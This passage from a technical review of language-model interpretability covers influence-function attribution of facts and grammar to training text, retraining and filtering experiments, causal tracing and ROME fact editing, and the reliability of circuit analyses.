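Suppose the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99 and an unrelated word a probability of 0.2. If their log-odds gradients match the query's gradient equally well, the two tokens should count equally. But cross-entropy multiplies the answer token's score by 0.01 and the unrelated word's by 0.8, so the unrelated word counts 80 times as much. For each token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, but length determines which tokens dominate the document's score.

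One document about a sorting rule illustrates the effect. Under cross-entropy, the highest-scoring tokens were names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the log-odds loss, the highest-scoring tokens were the names of the queues, which are the possible answers, and the document ranked 12th.

The two changes work best together. In one test of plain gradient similarity, with 50 documents per function plus distractors, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the ten best tokens, 0.35 with only the log-odds loss, and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all the tasks and settings, using both changes raised recall for each of six methods, by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (gradient similarity). The table gives the averages with 50 facts, before and after the two changes.

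| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TrackStar barely improves with distractors, possibly because scaling gradients to length 1 favours very short documents, but Yu and colleagues did not check this. BM25 does well because the query and its sources share distinctive words, namely the function names and the properties in the sorting rules.

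The log-odds correction is odd because it drops the factor 1 − p. Models train on cross-entropy, so this factor belongs in any estimate of how training on the document once more would change the model. A sentence that the model already predicts perfectly would change it little. But retraining starts from a model that has not yet learned the sentence, when 1 − p is close to 1. Dropping the factor therefore probably moves the score away from the document's present effect and towards its past contribution, which is what someone tracing a source wants to measure.

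The fine-tuning was also unusually harsh. It cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%, so the gradients come from models that had lost much of their general knowledge and reasoning ability. The benchmark gives every fact a single-token answer, so it is unclear how well the correction would work on long answers, such as the worked solutions in the research on reasoning.

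### Retraining on real facts

To test whether the correction matters outside invented data, Yu and colleagues used Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of Wikipedia facts. They fine-tuned a small version of mT5 and chose 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The benchmark's labels identify 11,522 of the roughly 1.56 million training examples as stating one of these facts. They used each method to pick the same number of examples to remove, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the examples.

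In the table, "corrected" means the log-odds loss, combined for EK-FAC with the ten best tokens. The drops are in percentage points.

| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kinds | Share of each fact's labelled examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 4.2 | 13% |
| TRAK, corrected | 40 | 11.7 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 | 10.9 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 46 | 13.9 | 28% |
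| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 76% |
| All labelled examples | 9 | 1.1 | 100% |

The correction clearly makes the estimates better for their intended purpose. TRAK's formula already used the log-odds but multiplied each document's score by its average 1 − p. Dropping that multiplier raised the effect of TRAK's selection from 8 points to 40. Limiting the score to the ten best tokens helped a lot on the invented facts but made little difference here.

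More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's corrected selection, which contained 28% of those examples, lowered it by 46. Park and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on this benchmark in 2023. These are measured effects of retraining, so the gap between influential text and fact-stating text does not depend on whether the influence formula is accurate.

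The result depends on the setting. mT5 had already trained on a great deal of web text, so it may have partly learned some of the facts it got wrong at first. Fine-tuning could then have mostly taught it how to answer that kind of question. Removing the influential examples also hurt performance on other facts of the same kinds (third column), which fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues infer that the selections include examples that teach a relation's answer pattern. But the removal hurt performance on the 50 facts about three times as much as on the others, so the selections also contain something specific to those 50. The labels may also have missed some statements of the facts, which would make the values in the last row too small.

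### Removing a property and looking for it again

Fine-tuning on planted facts is very different from pretraining. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that uses pretraining from scratch, though with small models. They filter the corpus for all sentences with some property, such as a grammatical pattern or a mention of both names in a fact. Then they train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. They take the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, and check whether influence methods rank the removed sentences highly.

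The models use the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each grammar query is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. For each factual query, the model has to rank the right answer above all the alternatives, about 30 on average.

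Sindlinger and colleagues rank training sentences by their influence on the right version in a pair minus their influence on the wrong one. This is more precise than a simple ranking because a sentence about cars might make both "There are few cars" and "There are all cars" more likely, which would not help the model choose between them. Unlike the tail-patch score, the subtraction also cancels much of the effect, for facts, of text that makes all answers of one type more likely.

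| Property | Right and wrong versions | Highest share of the top ten that had the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
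| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland / of another country | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some properties are more common than others. The figures for facts are low but far above chance, since the methods had to find what may have been as few as ten sentences naming both entities among five million others. The best figure, 86%, is for the pattern whose removal did the least damage in the larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences containing that pattern.

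BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, probably because subtracting the wrong version from the right one reduces the query to the word "himself". For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so BM25's low score there is little evidence about word matching. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

Many of the other sentences near the top were partly relevant. For words that need a negation, these included sentences with only a negation or only such a word. About 30% of the sentences with the full pattern used a different word from the query, so a sentence with "anymore" could support "at all". For reflexives and questions, the figure was below 3%.

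K-FAC also produced the ranking for Wikipedia facts described at the start, in which 66% of the top ten named only one entity. About a fifth of the top ten were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these contained a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling the gradients to length 1, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. If they are right, many of these fragments ranked highly because of estimation error. Between 4% and 9% of the top ten stated the same relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about Germany's capital for the query about Poland.

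Filtering reduced accuracy on facts less than one might expect. The filter removed every sentence that named both entities of a fact the full model had learned. It also removed sentences that named one of them, unless that name was very common. Yet accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

The net change combines large losses and gains. On Wikipedia, the filtered model failed to recall 261 facts that the full model recalled. If those counts use the same criterion as the accuracy figures, the full model recalled about 660 facts, so the filtered model lost roughly 40% of them and gained about 160 others. Some of the gains could come from the removal of competing wrong answers. For example, with "Warsaw" mostly gone from the corpus, the filtered model may rank "Prague" first as the capital of the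 Czech Republic where the full model did not.

Chance probably explains some of the changes too. The two models were trained on their text in different orders, and there was only one pair for each corpus. Some of the 261 facts may have been lost for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentences. For those facts, the influence methods could hardly be expected to find the deleted sentences, which would make the methods look worse than they are. Training several pairs with different random seeds would show how large this problem is.

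It is less clear how the filtered model still got the other 400 or so facts right. It may have guessed from the kind of answer that usually follows a kind of name, or inferred the facts from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and others (2025), who give both explanations for facts whose names never occur together in the training text. The filter could also have missed some statements of these facts, because it relies on matching names and aliases.

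### Grammar without direct examples

Researchers can separate direct from indirect evidence more cleanly when they study grammar. Direct evidence is text that contains the construction being tested, and indirect evidence is text that lacks the construction but still helps the model learn it. Filters based on sentence structure can remove most of the direct evidence, so if a model trained on the filtered text can still handle the construction, that ability must come largely from indirect evidence.

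Sindlinger and colleagues summarise several studies from 2024 that took this approach. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction, with help from related phrases. Patil and others removed a range of constructions from Wikipedia text, one at a time, and also found that models generalised without them. Oba and others inserted made-up words into the training text and got a negative result, as models learned from sentences like "w loves herself" but not from "w helping the child loves herself". Their task was different, though, because a model learning how a single new word behaves has only a few sentences to learn from, while it can learn a general rule from the whole corpus.

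These studies show that indirect evidence exists, but they mostly don't show what it consists of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for this evidence. They trained five copies of a model with 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in minimal pairs. They then set aside the sentences that matched a filter for direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

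They then removed those sentences and retrained the model from the same starting point, with the remaining data in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. They measured accuracy on pairs they had not used to choose the sentences.

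The damage was also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences chosen as influential for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the removed sentences were chosen for another phenomenon. So the method did not just find text that is good for learning English in general.

The influential sentences share more structure than vocabulary with the rule. Each filter lists the conditions a sentence must meet to count as direct evidence, and Dai and colleagues measured the fraction of the structural conditions that a sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this fraction varied, it was higher for the influential sentences than for the random ones, by a median factor of 4.7. The influential sentences' word overlap with the test pairs was only 15% to 33% higher, and removing the sentences with the most word overlap did less damage.

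One of the rules, for example, is that in a sentence like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", the reflexive must agree with "adults", not the nearer noun, "Victoria". One influential sentence for this rule is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive and a subject for it to agree with, but no relative clause between them, so it meets only some of the conditions. A model could plausibly learn most of the rule from sentences like this.

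In other cases the evidence is "indirect" only because of how the filter works. For agreement between words like "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, one influential sentence is "It is not positioned to compete with those products," which looks like a direct example of the rule. It passed because three of the filters, including this one, remove a construction only when it uses words from the test set, and "products" is not one of them. For these phenomena the experiment shows that a model generalises from one noun to another, which is less surprising than learning a rule without any examples.

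Dai and colleagues also found that removing 60,000 influential indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. But they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, so this doesn't show that indirect evidence is better. The comparison also covers only five phenomena, because the others had too few direct sentences. The same scarcity limits what we can conclude from their finding that direct evidence makes up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon. If a corpus has only 6,000 direct examples, they can't fill more than a tenth of the list. Direct examples were more common near the top of the rankings than in the corpus as a whole.

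The largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one, a rule for forming questions, the original models were right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A further drop is a real effect of removing the text, but it can hardly be a loss of knowledge. Dai and colleagues accept that in such cases the removal may just shift the model's preferences among the templates that generate the test sentences.

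### Removing names from the training text

For facts, the equivalent of a structural filter is a search for names. In the OLMo 2 experiments described at the start, Nadkarni and colleagues found that replacing the documents that named both entities in a fact partly stopped a model from learning it, while replacing every document that named either entity stopped it completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so a general decline in text quality did not cause the effect.

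Text that names only one of the entities in a fact may help a model answer a query without teaching it the fact. A model has little to attach a fact to if it has rarely seen the subject's name, and it is unlikely to produce an answer it has rarely seen. Sentences such as "Poland exported more apples last year" could therefore be necessary for the Warsaw query even though they contain nothing about capitals. An influence method that ranks them highly may measure their effect correctly, but they are unlikely to be the source of the fact.

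*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* separates the roles of names and facts in another way, by removing sentences from Persian text. The model could also learn the facts from English, so the Persian sentences might have served mainly to make it familiar with the Persian names. As a control, the researchers removed random sentences but kept every sentence that mentioned a tested name. Comparing the two removals separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text.

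Nadkarni and colleagues also tried exam questions, for which searching for two names doesn't find the relevant documents. For each question, they looked at the stretch of training just before the model learned it and replaced the 1,000 documents there that best matched the question and its answer. When they used BM25 to choose the documents, the smaller model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. When they used DPR, a search method that compares meanings, it fell to 59.4%. Always choosing the most common answer would give 25%.

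BM25 did more damage than DPR on all three question sets and for both model sizes. It was also better at finding documents that contained the answer, according to GPT-5's judgements on a sample. Moving the matching documents earlier in training had the opposite effect, and the model learned many of the answers sooner. In one case accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4%.

This is some of the best evidence that text containing the relevant knowledge affects what a model learns. In the mT5 retraining experiments, by contrast, removing the text BM25 selected had a fairly small effect. Timing may explain the difference. Nadkarni and colleagues removed text early in pretraining, just before the model first got an answer right, whereas mT5 had already finished pretraining when text was removed. However, Nadkarni and colleagues did not include an influence method, so their results do not show whether the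 documents BM25 selected were the most influential.

A more drastic intervention removes names altogether. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. A label stays the same within a document but means nothing outside it, so a biography keeps its structure and grammar while its facts are no longer connected to a particular person. The researchers trained models of up to three billion weights on this text and compared them with models trained on the original.

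Without text to consult, the new models scored close to chance on factual questions, even though the software had missed 10% to 13% of the names. When given the relevant passage, they did better than the ordinary models. One model with 1.7 billion weights scored 59.8% on the reading test SQuAD, compared with 55.9% for its counterpart, and 94.7 on a fact-checking test, compared with 86.9. All the models had some further training on each test.

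The improvement in reading is the more informative result because it shows that a model can learn to find and use information in a passage when its training text contains hardly any facts about named things. The loss of factual recall is partly a product of the test, because Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in the questions. No model could answer "Where was PERSON1 born?" without a passage to consult.

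### How much of the mismatch is error

For the invented functions, nearly all of the mismatch came from error in the standard score. Most of the standard methods scattered the true sources through the ranking, but they put nearly all of them at the top once the researchers changed the loss and ignored most of the tokens. The information about the source was therefore in the model. This may not always be so, because for the sorting rules even the best corrected method recovered only about half of the documents.

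With real facts, better estimates bring the rankings somewhat closer to the text that states the fact, but a large mismatch remains. The correction raised the share of labelled examples that TRAK selected from 13% to 24%. If the remaining mismatch were mostly error, removing all the labelled examples should have hurt the model more than removing a flawed selection, but it hurt much less. Most of the remaining mismatch on that benchmark therefore seems to be real, although much of it may reflect how a model that already has some of the knowledge learns to answer, rather than where it first encountered the fact.

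The evidence from pretraining supports the same conclusion, but less exactly. For grammar, retraining confirms that text without the construction can have a large effect, and the structure of that text explains why. For facts, deleting the sentences that name both entities leaves much of the knowledge intact. The fragments and single names in the rankings probably reflect both real influence and error, but the proportions are unknown because none of these studies removed those items from a pretraining corpus and retrained the model.

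This also affects how to interpret Chang and colleagues' much larger search, in which, for about half of the facts, none of the ten most influential passages stated the fact. Their model had read the whole corpus twice and knew many of the facts well, which is when cross-entropy obscures influence the most. A log-odds version might find more of the missing passages, especially for common facts. But they attributed TRAK's poor results partly to its loss, which was a form of the log-odds, so the correction may not work on a corpus that large.

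## Causal mediation: which parts of the model carry a fact

Researchers use causal mediation analysis to find the parts of a trained model that an answer depends on, whereas influence estimates and retraining connect the answer to training text.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The statistics come from work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001, and Vig and others brought them to language models in 2020, as Mueller and colleagues recount. The method compares a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted version that hides or replaces something important, such as the name of the subject. If p is the probability of the right answer, the effects for a chosen component are:

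total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

indirect effect = p(corrupted, but with the component's clean value) − p(corrupted)

direct effect = p(clean, but with the component's corrupted value) − p(corrupted)

The total effect is everything the hidden information contributes to the answer. The indirect effect is the part the component can deliver by itself, and the direct effect is the part that reaches the output by other routes.

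In a neural network, the last two often don't add up to the first. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that two attention heads carry the relevant information. The table shows what happens to one of the heads in two invented cases.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Indirect effect | 0.9 | 0 |
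| Direct effect | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drop from corrupting this head in the clean run | 0 | 0.9 |

Restoring components shows which ones are sufficient, while damaging them shows which ones the model needs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing both and checking that the effects hold for new prompts.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a version of this method for facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with three runs of the same model:

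1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens as they enter the model.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one internal state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

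They repeat the third run for every combination of token and layer, which takes 280 runs for a ten-token prompt and a 28-layer model. The results show where a clean state brings the answer back.

An example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after corruption, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring some state raised the probability to 0.5 (an invented value). The fraction recovered would be:

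(p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted)) = (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54

Restoring that state would recover just over half of the probability that the noise removed. The fraction can exceed 1 if the restored state raises the probability above its clean value, and it can be negative if the state makes the answer even less likely than the noise did.

Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together. The Space Needle example restored ten MLP layers at a time, so the map traces information to a band of layers rather than a single layer.

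### The middle layers at the end of the subject's name

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

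Most of the effect at the subject's last token came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers also restored a state while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so that effect depended on the later MLPs processing them. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not remove the effect.

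From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

They tested the proposal by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns a key, k, into a value, v. The key is the activation that the subject's name produces at its last token. The value is an output that makes the model give the new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME then changes the matrix to

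W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes the directions that keys from other text usually take. Its inverse reduces the change along those directions, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for almost every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which matched the average tracing results. They were also one-directional, so changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is" does not change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that a document had little influence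 when its phrases came in the reverse order.

### Tracing and editing

Tracing and editing results matched when averaged across facts, which looked like strong evidence that tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could also predict the best layer to edit for each individual fact.

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, it measured how much of the answer each layer recovered and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor usually edit, yet the edits still worked.

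The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

This test left little variance for causal tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so a large part of the variance probably came from its failure there. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was clearest for an artificial task that trained the model to give the right answer despite the same noisy subject used in causal tracing.

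Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact is a different problem from editing it. Tracing finds which of the model's internal states carry the fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing requires a place where changing the weights will alter the answer, and there may be many such places. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so an edit in one layer can override what others contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to.

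Later work mostly accepts this distinction. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that tracing can correctly locate a fact even if it doesn't identify the best weights to edit. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes restoring activations as a way to find where a signal takes effect as the model runs, and tries to find the signal's source in the weights by other means.

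Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, questioned whether researchers should look for single MLPs. They removed connections between the parts of GPT-2 Medium one at a time and kept only those that mattered for a given kind of fact. The remaining circuit combined attention heads and MLPs from many layers. With less than 10% of the connections, it kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to build the circuit, while random circuits of the same size failed. The test is lenient because it counts an answer as correct if it is among the ten most likely tokens.

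Their circuits also help explain Hase and colleagues' result. After a ROME edit, the new information mostly entered at the edited layer, and attention heads in later layers then carried it to the end of the prompt. If those heads pick up the information no matter which earlier layer it enters at, the edit does not have to be in the layer that supplied the original fact.

### Arithmetic and tasks shown by example

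Mediation identifies different components for arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* tested GPT-J on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. The researchers copied the output of one MLP or attention block from the first question into the second and measured how far the answer moved towards the first question's result. The MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last token of the prompt, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

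A large effect could mean that these MLPs hold the result, or just that they pass on the numbers. To find out, the researchers used pairs of sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs' share fell to 4.4%, so they mostly carry the result rather than the numbers. The effect of attention kept much the same pattern across layers, which suggests that it brings the numbers to the end of the prompt.

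The late MLPs were also less important for other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it recalled facts. For facts, the largest effects were at the subject's name. Within the same layer, the 400 most important neurons for arithmetic overlapped with the 400 most important for facts no more than two random sets would.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at what such neurons do. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on one-step arithmetic problems, measured by the score the model gave the right answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer mattered in the later MLPs. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely.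 For 226 − 68, several such neurons each favour a set of answers that includes 158, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither follows a general algorithm nor looks up memorised sums. Ruis and colleagues found that pages showing a procedure were influential for arithmetic, but this does not show that the network carries out that procedure internally. Their models wrote out the steps, and a model could learn from such pages which steps to write while getting the result of each step from rough rules it learned from many other pages.

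Mediation has also identified components that carry a task rather than a fact. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word whose pair the model had to complete. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on intact lists.

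"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects the ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest average effect across many tasks, then adds up their average outputs for one task to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. With Llama 2 70B, using more heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

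The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never gave an antonym after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", but did so 67.7% of the time with the vector. The vector doesn't contain any particular answer, since it produced the opposites of many words. A component can therefore be decisive for an answer without containing any fact that the answer states.

### Different ways to reach the same answer

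A correct answer doesn't indicate how the model arrived at it. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, a model might recall the fact or guess Sweden because the name looks Swedish. Saynova and colleagues built sets of prompts for four cases and traced each separately in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

- In exact recall, the model gives the right answer for several wordings of the question, the subject is well known, and nothing in the name gives the answer away.
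- For heuristics, the researchers invented the people, so the model could not have learned anything about them. They kept the answers that it gave consistently and that one simple cue, such as the look of the name, could explain.
- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type but changes with the wording.
- In generic text, the model continues an ordinary sentence without having to supply a fact.

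Only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position was decisive. When the researchers mixed recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal numbers, the average showed the peak again, even though about two thirds of the prompts did not show it when traced separately.

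This qualifies the 2022 result. Of the 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL gets right, Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The peak seems to be real, but specific to recall rather than common to all correct answers. The evidence for GPT-2 XL comes from only 191 distinct facts, though the Llama models gave similar results with about 600 each. The patterns also depended on how probable the answers were, so some of the difference between the cases may come from the model's confidence.

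Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, separated recall from copying. They wrote passages that contradict facts the model learned in training, for example by implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then prompted the model for the fact. An output of "Rome" means the model used the passage, and "Paris" means it relied on its training.

They hid the subject's tokens, then restored all the states of one token at a time. When GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B did not use the passage, the MLPs at the subject's last token had a large effect, as in exact recall. When the models used the passage, no single component had an especially large effect. A classifier given only these effects distinguished the two kinds of answer with 92.8% accuracy for GPT-2 XL, where guessing would give 50%. Saynova and colleagues' classifiers, which chose between four cases, were right 72% to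 78% of the time.

Changing a model's internal states also gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) found that correct answers withstood larger changes on average than incorrect ones. In comparisons of one correct and one incorrect answer from Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, the correct answer was more robust about 71% of the time. That is not reliable enough for judging a single answer.

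Sorting answers this way could make the comparison between influence and knowledge fairer. Chang and colleagues' rankings linked the answer about the Ethiopian runner Alemayehu Shumye to passages about other people named Alemayehu. If the model was guessing from the name, a good influence method should find those passages, even though they don't state the fact. A better test would use only answers that tracing identifies as exact recall, because text that states the fact should matter most for those.

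### How reliable the maps are

All these experiments put the network into states that might never arise from ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured similar shifts in real models for three common kinds of intervention.

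Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it could also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway might produce the answer the researchers expected. Grant and colleagues stress that finding a shift does not mean the result is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which presents test cases with known correct verdicts, notes that researchers still disagree about how often these misleading pathways occur. It also lists self-repair as a complication, in which later layers compensate for damage to an earlier one and so hide its importance.

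The choice of corruption also matters. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different kinds of noise, but Monea and colleagues found causal tracing highly sensitive to the type and amount of noise, so they replaced the subject's tokens instead. Averages over many facts may be more stable than maps for individual facts, which could explain some of the disagreement.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact indirect effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small and measured how much they vary across prompts. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. This variation may well reflect real differences in how much a connection matters for different prompts, but it makes estimates from small samples unreliable.

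Most studies of whole circuits use faster approximations, and these were noisier. When Méloux and colleagues drew new samples from the same prompts and searched again, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections found in either. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an overlap of 80%. But in a Llama model with one billion weights, changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 10%. The researchers tested only small models on three simple tasks, and they note that a stable core might remain while less important connections change.

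*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a more stable case, in which the effects of the five most important heads barely differed between five training runs of small models trained only on modular arithmetic. There may be few ways for such models to solve the task, so this is weak evidence about models trained on general text. Broad findings, such as the role of the middle MLPs in recall, have more support than detailed circuit diagrams because they rest on averages over many prompts and have held up in several models.

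### Why a location does not identify a source

The evidence indicates that models use task-relevant information and that researchers can identify, at least roughly, where in the model it affects the answer. It does not show which training text the information came from.

Causal mediation analysis does not use the training documents, so two different bodies of text that produced the same weights would give identical total, direct and indirect effects.

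Causal mediation can slightly narrow down what kind of training text a fact came from. If tracing indicates that a model recalled Warsaw's country rather than guessing it, some of the training text probably connected Warsaw with Poland. But the connection might come from one clear statement, a thousand repetitions, or many passages that merely mention both.

ROME's edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris is an extreme example. After the edit, causal tracing should find that the edited layer carries the new answer at the subject's last token. This would correctly identify where the model carries the answer, even though no training document stated that the Space Needle is in Paris.

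## From training text to internal components

Influence functions can also estimate which training text shaped a component, because the derivation works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, not only for the loss on a query. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the query's loss with f, a measure of how well one component does its job. They also keep only the weights that belong to that component:

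influence(z, component) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, g(z) is the gradient of the loss on training document z, and H is the curvature, all restricted to the component's weights. A positive score means that giving document z more weight in training would strengthen the component's function. The formula has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, whereas f should rise.

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues left attention weights out of their scores, so this method covers a part of the network that their rankings omitted.

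### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "A B" appears and "A" comes up again later, the head raises the probability of "B". In an article about Alemayehu Shumye, for instance, it would make "Shumye" more likely after the second "Alemayehu", even if the name never appeared in the training data. Induction heads often depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends mostly to the token before the current one.

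Chen and colleagues measured an induction head's function on random tokens repeated several times. They defined f as how much the head's output directly favours the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Because the tokens are random, a head can have a high f without knowledge of any subject.

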